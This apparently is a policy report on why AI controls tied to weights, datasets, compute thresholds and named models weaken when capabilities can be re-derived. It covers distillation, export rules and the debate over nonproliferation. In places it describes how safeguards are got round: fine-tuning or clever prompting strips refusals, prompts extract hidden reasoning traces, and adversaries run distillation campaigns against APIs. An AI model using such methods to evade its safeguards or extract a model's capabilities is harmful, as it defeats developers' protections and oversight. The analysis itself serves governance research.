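# Why AI controls tied to weights, datasets and compute thresholds fail once capabilities can be re-derived

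## The artifacts of an AI model and the controls attached to them

Many of the laws and security measures that govern advanced AI apply to a specific, identifiable artifact, such as a file of model weights, a dataset, a named model, or a training run above a certain size. Whether an artifact-tied control applies depends on which artifact someone holds, sends or makes, not on what the system can do. Examples include an export licence for one company's model file and a law whose duties begin at a set amount of computation.

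Critics object that a developer can often reproduce a capability in a new artifact that the controls do not cover, for instance by training a new model on an old one's answers. If they are right, the controls work only temporarily. How long they work, and whether another kind of rule would do better, depends a good deal on how developers build models.

### From data to a released model

Commercial developers publish little about their training, so the model whose development is easiest to follow comes from a research institute. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Olmo 3, a family of language models, along with the data, code and intermediate versions behind it. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of development.

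The first artifact is the dataset of training text. The team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), including web pages and academic papers, and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. The dataset is big but quite portable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the first-stage data for the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

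The first large training run, called pretraining, comes next. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. It predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter runs followed, one on material rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. These runs produced a file of weights, called the base model, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the team saved along the way. At the usual two bytes per weight, the file is 64 gigabytes. The product of some seven weeks' work on about a thousand processors therefore fits on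 a memory stick, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token, which gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger Olmo 3. Nobody can steal or ship a training run, but this report counts it as an artifact because a law can apply to runs above a given size.

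A base model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training, meaning all the training after that, turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team trained the base model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Many of the examples were synthetic data, meaning that another model had written them. Each step left its own dataset and weights. The team made several finished models from the one base model, including "Think", which reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct", which replies directly.

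Post-training uses far fewer resources than pretraining. It used 45 billion tokens across the Olmo 3 family, under one per cent of the pretraining figure, and took about nine of the 56 days the team needed to produce the 32-billion-weight Think model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of all 56 days at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. That figure covers running the recipe once but excludes the research that produced it.

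### Holding the weights and using the model

A developer can keep a finished model's weights private or publish them. If it keeps them private, customers use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The developer can log and filter this traffic and close accounts. These measures, and training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, are its safeguards.

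According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, someone who holds a model's weights can run it without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, and study it to build a competitor. The article adds that an adversary may not need the weights, since API access can be enough to extract the information it wants.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot undo the release. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, observed that removing a model from a download site does not help once users can pass copies to each other. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Safeguards do not survive release very well either, since users can get round them by fine-tuning (further training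 on a comparatively small dataset) or clever prompting, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

"Open" covers a range of practices, though. Alibaba published the final weights of its Qwen 3 models but not their training data. The Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) came with all its datasets and separate weights for each step of post-training, so outsiders can inspect its lineage, the record of what it derives from. Its developers also ask downloaders to accept a use policy first.

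US export law has long distinguished between transferring software and providing access to it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the traditional position that letting a foreigner use software on a US server is not an export, as long as the user cannot download it and receives no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department departed from this position in June 2026, when its letter to the AI company Anthropic treated API access as requiring a licence.

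### What counts as a capability

All these measures are ultimately about capability, which is harder to define than a file. A capability is what a system can do at a stated level of performance, with stated tools and effort. A claim about capability means very little without the tools and effort, because the same weights may fail at a calculation unaided but manage it easily with a program to run, or miss a problem on the first attempt but solve it on the hundredth.

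A model's score depends partly on how the test is worded. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which correcting the prompt template, the fixed text around each question, raised a model's scores by more than the reinforcement learning under study. Their own small trial models scored no better than chance on some tasks, so they needed finer measures to tell those models apart. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data.

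Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, and a test with little of it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. In tests reported by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers for technical information of the kind that US arms-export rules restrict, and every model produced some in at least one category. The testers used plain questions and no tricks, so a determined user would probably have got more. But the test items weren't designed to check whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't prove that the models could deliver a working weapon part.

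### Why regulators chose artifacts

A rule about something regulators can count has an obvious appeal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute in particular attracted them. They can detect it, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of power. They can deny it to someone by restricting the sale of advanced chips, and they can measure it in operations. Weights have some of the same advantages, since a file sits on identifiable servers and has an owner, and a named model is even simpler to write a rule about.

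A rule based on compute can also apply earlier than one based on capability, because a developer plans its compute before training starts, whereas capability can't be tested until there is a model.

Classifying a model file once is also far easier for an agency than judging the model's outputs. Deciding whether a single piece of technical information falls under US export rules can take an expert hours, according to Just Security, and the answer may change with the recipient's nationality and location. A popular model gives millions of answers a day. The statute behind US export controls also calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes in its own support. A published number fits that description better than an examiner's judgement does.

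The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). But Ansari finds that regulators have relied on the compute figures developers report, with no independent technical means of checking them.

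### The main kinds of control

| Kind of control | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of weights | US rule of January 2025: secure storage for certain exported weights | Never enforced; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Export licensing of weights | Same rule: licence for closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
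| Withheld or filtered datasets | Evo 2, a genome model: training data without viruses that infect animals or plants | Voluntary choice by the developers |
| Compute thresholds | EU AI Act: extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| Orders on named models | US letter of June 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | BIS's parent department eased it for some users within two weeks |

The two active legal examples work differently. Under the EU Act, as Ansari describes it, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The US government told one company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could have two of its models. The United States also had a compute threshold for reporting to the government until President Trump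 revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Data filtering assumes that a model cannot easily learn what is not in its training data. The concern behind it, as described in the BIS rule's preamble, is that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences might supply the protocols and troubleshooting a non-expert would need to make a weapon.

Published weights mostly escape the American measures. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating them. The government's voluntary safety review of new models also apparently leaves them out, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. By contrast, Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a tiered system, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier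 models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

### The US export rule on weights

The first two rows of the table come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry covered no existing model when it was issued.

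Sending such weights to anyone abroad would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. Companies headquartered in those countries could have used an exception instead if they kept the weights outside China and certain other states, in a facility that met the rule's security standards. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained abroad on chips under US export control.

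Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and meant to rescind it. The rule remained legally in effect for another year and a half, although many accounts date its rescission to May 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the audit office of Congress, found in May 2026 that it was still in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights was removed with it. Because the rule was never enforced, it provides no evidence about whether licensing weights slows their spread.

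Its text is still instructive because the drafters knew that weights can be modified. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a note on foreign-made weights, under which a controlled model includes fine-tuned and compressed versions. For a closed model built on an open one, the licence requirement applied if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the model's total training operations, whichever was higher. If the open model had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that added 3 × 10²⁵ would have needed a licence, since a quarter of the new total is 2.75 × 10²⁵. A company that added 2.6 × 10²⁵ would not, although its model would also have passed 10²⁶ in total.

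The rule exempted open-weight models altogether. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model available, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. BIS evidently saw little point in requiring a license for a model's weights when anyone could download equally capable ones.

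## The argument from re-derivation, premise by premise

The Diffusion Rule exempted weights if anyone could download others at least as capable for free. If no such weights exist yet, someone may still be able to produce them by re-derivation, which means building a new artifact that has a controlled capability without copying the controlled artifact.

Theft is different because the thief gets the controlled artifact. Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US Senate committee that whoever steals a model gets its capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars behind it. Copying, with or without permission, produces a second instance of the same weights. Independent invention means reaching the capability with no help from the earlier model, not even the knowledge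 that it exists. A developer who re-derives a capability uses something from the earlier work, perhaps the model's answers or just the knowledge that the capability is possible, but doesn't take the weights.

Stealing a weights file breaks the rule that protects it, but re-deriving the capability may not. Theft can still help with re-derivation, although a model built with stolen know-how would be a new artifact. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner points out that secrets of this kind may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs often take them along.

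### Six hard cases

Asking whether the maker needed the controlled weights settles most of the disputed cases. If the maker did need them, the result is a copy or an adaptation, and lawmakers can cover it by defining the artifact more broadly.

| Case | Is the artifact new? | Is the capability the same? | Re-derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights file | No | Yes | No, theft |
| Compressed copy | Only as a file | Nearly, unless the compression is extreme | No, copying |
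| Merger of two models | Yes | Varies | No, if the controlled weights went into it |
| Student trained on a teacher's answers | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Model built from published methods | Yes | Possibly | Yes, though close to independent invention |
| Old model with better tools | No | On some tasks | No, but the rule misses it anyway |

A compressed copy stores each weight in fewer bits. Cutting sixteen bits to four would shrink the larger Olmo 3 file from 64 gigabytes to about 16. A search for identical files would miss the compressed copy, even though the compression program worked directly from the original weights. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Alibaba has pushed hard for four-bit versions of its Qwen models, and adds that some research has found that performance drops at extremely low precision. The Diffusion Rule treated compressed versions as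 the same model as the original.

Merging combines the weights of two models, most simply by averaging them number by number. It works best when both models were built from the same base model. The merged model may have skills from both originals or do worse than either. Merging involves almost no training, so it would add very little to the total under a legal test that counts added operations, like the Diffusion Rule's test for closed models built on open ones.

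The student model is the central case. It has its own weights, and the teacher's developer may never have given anyone access to the teacher's. Toner says that distillation cannot steal a model "wholesale", since it supplies only part of what a training pipeline needs. But *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a student can inherit competence more easily than restraint, especially if the teacher was safe mainly because of filters around it. The student may then be both weaker and less restricted than its teacher.

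A developer who works from published methods, knowing only that someone else has succeeded, gets nothing from the old model except the knowledge that the attempt is worth funding. This case counts as re-derivation here because that knowledge removes a large risk, but no record of lineage would connect the new model to the old one.

An older model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Niels Provos replicated findings from Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by running two commercially available models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in a harness, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. Replicating a finding is probably easier than making it first, so this doesn't show that the older models are as capable as Mythos. Still, an order that names Mythos would not restrict this setup.

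### The four premises

The case against an artifact-tied control runs as follows.

1. The rule's purpose is to control a capability, but its text names an artifact.
2. Someone can produce the capability in an artifact that the rule does not name.
3. The people whom the rule targets can afford this soon enough to matter.
4. No other rule applies to the new artifact.

Therefore the rule does not contain the capability.

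All four premises must hold for the same rule and the same capability. An argument fails this condition if, for example, its evidence that imitation is cheap comes from exam-style benchmarks and its evidence of danger comes from expert hacking. The old model with better tools satisfies the premise about unnamed artifacts but isn't a case of re-derivation, so the argument covers slightly more than its name suggests.

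### Containment and delay

A control contains a capability if the people it targets never get the capability, or get it only once it is no longer dangerous in their hands. A control delays a capability if they get it later than they otherwise would have. If the four premises are true, the control fails to contain the capability. It could still delay the capability, because re-derivation takes time and may be necessary only because of the control, but the premises don't establish how long the delay is.

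The distinction between blocking proliferation and delaying it is much older than AI controls. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress that export controls "cannot completely block such proliferation" of weapons of mass destruction. It still supported them, because making a weapons programme more expensive and difficult gives other measures time to work.

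Commey (2026) models the idea mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A group can obtain a substitute for a restricted model by several routes, including theft, distillation, its own development and a rival's release. Each route *j* has a rate λⱼ, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds. The group needs only one route to succeed, so if the routes are independent, the expected wait is 1/λ, where λ is the sum of the rates.

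Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's rate of acquiring a capability is 0.5 per year through distillation and 0.5 per year through all other routes combined. Its expected wait is one year. A control that shuts off distillation entirely doubles the expected wait to two years, which is a substantial delay. But it hardly contains the capability, because the chance that the group still lacks it after five years is e^(−0.5×5), about 8 per cent. The expected wait would be shorter than two years if the group moved its effort to the routes that remain open.

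### Whether the rule's purpose is containment

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models fits the first premise well, because officials were worried about hacking ability but the order named two products. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the stated reason was a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards.

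Many artifact-tied rules have another purpose, however. The EU's compute threshold determines which developers have extra safety duties, and a developer who fulfils them has complied even if a rival reproduces the model a month later. Liability law also depends on an artifact, because a court has to connect a harm to a product and the product to a maker. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the EU's revised product liability directive treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. A record of who received which file can help investigators trace a leak even if others build the same capability independently.

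Re-derivation doesn't defeat rules like these, though it can weaken them if the new model's maker is anonymous or beyond the court's reach. Whether the premise holds for a given rule depends on the rule's text, its stated purpose and what its regulators count as success. Export controls on dangerous capabilities are the most vulnerable to the argument, because their defenders usually promise to stop someone from getting those capabilities.

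### Whether another artifact can have the same capability

A student model may learn only some of its teacher's capabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models tend to catch up quickly on key benchmarks but still can't match the best closed models at working robustly as agents in varied situations. He treats specific cybersecurity skills as a separate, less clear question. Commey similarly argues that a model that can replace another at finding software flaws may be no use for carrying out an intrusion or deploying a fix. So this premise may hold for some of a model's capabilities but not others.

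Distillation also requires access to a teacher model's output, so nobody outside can distil from a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house. But this protection is limited, because a developer working from published methods needs no teacher. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also points out that once one Chinese company has acquired an American model's abilities, other Chinese companies can freely distil from that company's model.

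CNAS, a Washington think tank, says that to measure how much distillation contributes, analysts would have to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. But outsiders have neither the base model nor its private training data, and the distilled data is scattered across the companies that host American models. The runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that distillation transfers technical skills most easily, or that Chinese developers chose to invest in profitable skills.

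CNAS nonetheless thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, arguing that capable firms would be unlikely to run such large extraction campaigns if they gained nothing from them. Toner accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it is the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. The premise can still be true if she is right, because only one route has to work. To establish it for a particular capability, testers would have to give the restricted model and the supposed substitute the same tasks, tools and effort, and the substitute would have to do about as well.

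### Whether the targets can afford it in time

The case for this premise rests on falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

where *i* is the money invested in compute, *fₕ* converts money into operations and *fₐ* converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *fₕ* and better algorithms raise *fₐ*, so a given performance needs less money every year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

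The pace of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement would fall to 10²³ in a little over six years at the low rate and in about 20 months at the high one. A regulator who needs three years to prepare would have enough time at the low rate but not at the high one.

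There is also an objection based on the same equation. Better chips and algorithms raise what every budget can buy, including the largest. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and it means that big investors can stay ahead while older capabilities spread behind them. Because those capabilities still spread, the effect helps a rule meant to preserve a lead much more than one meant to keep a particular weapon from everybody else. Pilz and colleagues also note that large training runs need skilled engineers as well as compute. A small terrorist cell almost certainly doesn't have such people, though a well-funded national laboratory does.

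But the cell may not need them. If the laboratory publishes its weights, everyone who can download and run the file benefits from the laboratory's skill and compute. The barrier fails if even one developer re-derives the capability and releases it.

The answer therefore depends on whom the rule targets. Commey's baseline case assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and that ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers, take about 1.43. These figures aren't measured. If they hold and the developer withholds its model, about 15 per cent of the adversaries and 25 per cent of the defenders would still lack the capability after two years, as would nearly all opportunists who can't pursue substitutes. Withholding would thus hold back casual misusers most, then defenders, and sophisticated adversaries least. Commey doesn't conclude that release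 is better, since casual misuse and irreversible harm can outweigh the benefit to defenders.

We could settle this premise with dated evidence of when a restricted model first showed the capability, when the rule's targets had it, and what they spent to get it. "Soon enough to matter" also depends on how quickly defenders can prepare, which a record of model releases doesn't show.

### Whether some other rule applies

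The argument is easiest to overstate when it considers controls one at a time, because more than one usually applies. A model that needs no export licence may still have been trained on chips that needed one, or on answers obtained in breach of the teacher model's terms of service. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025. That requirement also applies to a re-derived model if it is offered to the public.

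Some controls work from outside the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes behaviour trained into the weights, which a fine-tuner can remove, from limits that the serving software enforces, such as a sandbox or a check on which tools the model may use. The software limits can still work after someone alters the weights, unless that person also runs the software, as someone who downloads an open-weight model usually does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes combining four layers of protection against the removal of safeguards: hardware-level logging of training runs, safety tests repeated after a model changes, norms for release, and liability for those who deploy modified models.

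Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a much stricter combination, centred on a ceiling on training compute. He says the ceiling works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trainable below it are not dangerous. Better algorithms can undermine both conditions, and methods for training across many small clusters can undermine the first. His regime would therefore bring large stocks of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let states inspect each other. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor the running of models, which is much harder because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train may run on a handful.

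A determined group of governments could therefore make the fourth premise false for quite a long time, but only with a system far more intrusive than any now in force. A lawyer could test the premise against existing law by taking one re-derived model and checking every rule that might apply to its chips, data, maker, release and use. If a foreign company had published the weights and an American had downloaded them, the lawyer would find very little US law that applied. Laws against the eventual crime would still apply, as would rules on physical supplies, such as the screening of DNA orders. The supply rules may prevent the harm even though the capability can no longer be contained.

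### Toner's case against nonproliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees with advocates of strict control that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready. She rejects the inference that the only answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time, which regulators can follow by watching the largest and most expensive projects. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. Reaching a given level gets cheaper every year, and Toner says it is often only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a laptop with a good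 gaming chip. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem. She compares it to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, so that controls become more invasive and less effective, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner still values keeping the newest models private for a while, and wants society to use that time to strengthen its defences. Her claim doesn't apply to frontier targets, for which she finds chip export controls much more realistic, or to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She also concedes that adaptation may not be enough if progress is very fast.

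Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling what developers build, and how it spreads, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calling nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. A country that relied on nonproliferation and neglected its defences would be in serious trouble after one breakthrough that made training cheap. They still accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

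### The case for denial

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend the position that Toner attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for several lines of defence to keep potentially catastrophic AI from rogue actors, because terrorists with such AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale. It proposes tracking advanced chips and stopping their smuggling, protecting weights, and building safeguards into the models people can use. This answers the complaint about a single chokepoint, but it doesn't remove the problem of falling costs, since fewer chips would be enough each year.

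Denial can also be aimed at rival states. CNAS wants action against distillation because distillation lets Chinese developers make larger gains than they could alone and frees their scarce chips for other work. Just Security adds that companies which extract capabilities without paying for the compute, engineering and safety work behind them erode the economic basis of the American lead, and that the results may reach the Chinese military. In Toner's terms, this is mostly a frontier target, so her argument largely doesn't apply to it. Against this, Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls pushed Chinese companies to develop cheaper, open alternatives. The narrowing is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show how wide the gap would have been without the controls.

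Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts as Toner, and argues that if a dangerous capability becomes cheap soon after it first appears, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, governments should prevent the first model with that capability from being trained. They should start tracking chips now, while most are still in a few large data centres. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, is closer to Toner. In his model, falling costs steadily increase the number of actors who want a capability, until enforcement may cost more than a government can sustain. He recommends using the time that controls provide to guard the scarce inputs that turn an AI capability into an attack.

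Toner and Sytsma are more persuasive about capabilities that several laboratories already have, since these can no longer be prevented at source and enforcement gets harder every year. Barnett's case is strongest for capabilities that no model has yet and against which no defence would be ready in time. Pilz and colleagues think attackers in biotechnology may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models. But governments might not recognise such a capability before someone trains a model that has it, and Barnett himself says that no reliable warning sign exists.

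## Distillation: how a capability passes through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Outsiders can study distillation more easily than any other route to re-derivation, because a university group can train a small student and compare its scores before and after. The student learns a good deal from the teacher in such experiments, but how much depends on the skill and on how good the student already was.

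### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to save money. A very large model, or the averaged predictions of several models, is usually more accurate than a small model but costs too much to serve to many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained a small model to imitate a large one. They wrote that a model's knowledge, which people tend to identify with its weights, can be viewed more abstractly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A second set of weights, different in number and arrangement, can hold much the same mapping, which is a problem for any rule tied to a weights file.

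A model that classifies images gives every possible answer a probability, and even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". The probabilities show roughly which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

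The training program makes the student's probabilities, *q*, approach the teacher's, *p*. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

Suppose a sentence has three possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

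A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if the two sets matched. To reduce it, the program changes the student's raw score for each token in the direction opposite to the sign of *q* − *p*. Here the differences are −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, so it raises the first token's score and lowers the other two.

A very confident teacher causes a difficulty, because it puts almost all the probability on one answer and the rest hardly affects the sum. Hinton and colleagues solved this by dividing the raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. If the correct answers are known, the student can learn from them too, and the full loss is then

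*L* = (1 − *w*) *T*² *H*(*p*, *q*) + *w* *H*(*y*, *q*₁)

where *y* is the correct answer, *q*₁ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and *w* is a small weight. *H* is the cross-entropy, which equals the divergence plus an amount that depends only on the teacher (or on the label), so making one small makes the other small. The factor *T*² keeps the two terms in balance, since a higher temperature weakens the first.

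On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train a small "student" network from the large "teacher". The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. This suggests that a student can learn what its data leaves out, although the network was tiny and the method needs the teacher's probabilities.

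According to Quanta Magazine, a conference rejected the paper, and Vinyals, discouraged, moved on to other topics. Interest in distillation grew as models became too expensive to run. In 2019, developers distilled Google's language model BERT into a smaller version, DistilBERT, which businesses and researchers adopted widely.

### Training on answers alone

Commercial APIs normally return text without the probabilities behind it. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original method of distillation impossible through such an API. In the simpler method that people now call distillation, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token, as with any other text.

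This works because each answer is a sample from the teacher's probabilities. In the example above, when the teacher chooses the first token, training pushes the student towards that token. But the teacher chooses the second token 20 per cent of the time and the third 10 per cent, so over many samples the average push on the three tokens is −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, as before. The student can therefore learn from answers instead of probabilities, though it needs more of them.

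*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early case from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query. The developer pays the American company once and can use the answer in every later training run.

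### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS distinguishes four things a developer can get from a stronger model. The most obvious is synthetic data. The stronger model writes practice tasks, scenarios and solutions, and the developer chooses the prompts to suit the skills it wants its own model to learn.

Reasoning traces are the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. They make good training material because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that without the traces the data would be very hard to train on. Many American developers now hide the traces because they are so useful for training, but CNAS says cleverly written prompts can still get a model to reveal them.

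A developer can also use the teacher to remove duplicates, junk and subtle errors from data the developer already owns. Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and its grades become the reward. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has converted a whole codebase to another programming language with every connected feature intact.

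When the teacher cleans data and grades answers, the student may never train on anything the teacher wrote, so a search of its training data for copied answers would find nothing. But Lambert doubts that grading has mattered much so far. He writes that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and that Chinese companies couldn't afford to use the strongest American models this way. Anthropic has reported some use of its models in such a pipeline, but he thinks the quantities would suit a small experiment.

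### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, together with six smaller student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, without using reinforcement learning on the students. The scores below are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt.

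| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier maths (MATH-500) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
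| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student model could run on a phone. It scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on competition mathematics but was much worse at science and programming. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have badly overestimated how much of R1's capability the student had acquired.

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had produced R1's reasoning. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems, against 72.6 per cent for the student of the same size. At this scale, imitating R1 took less compute and gave better results than repeating its training. DeepSeek nevertheless concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still need stronger base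 models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

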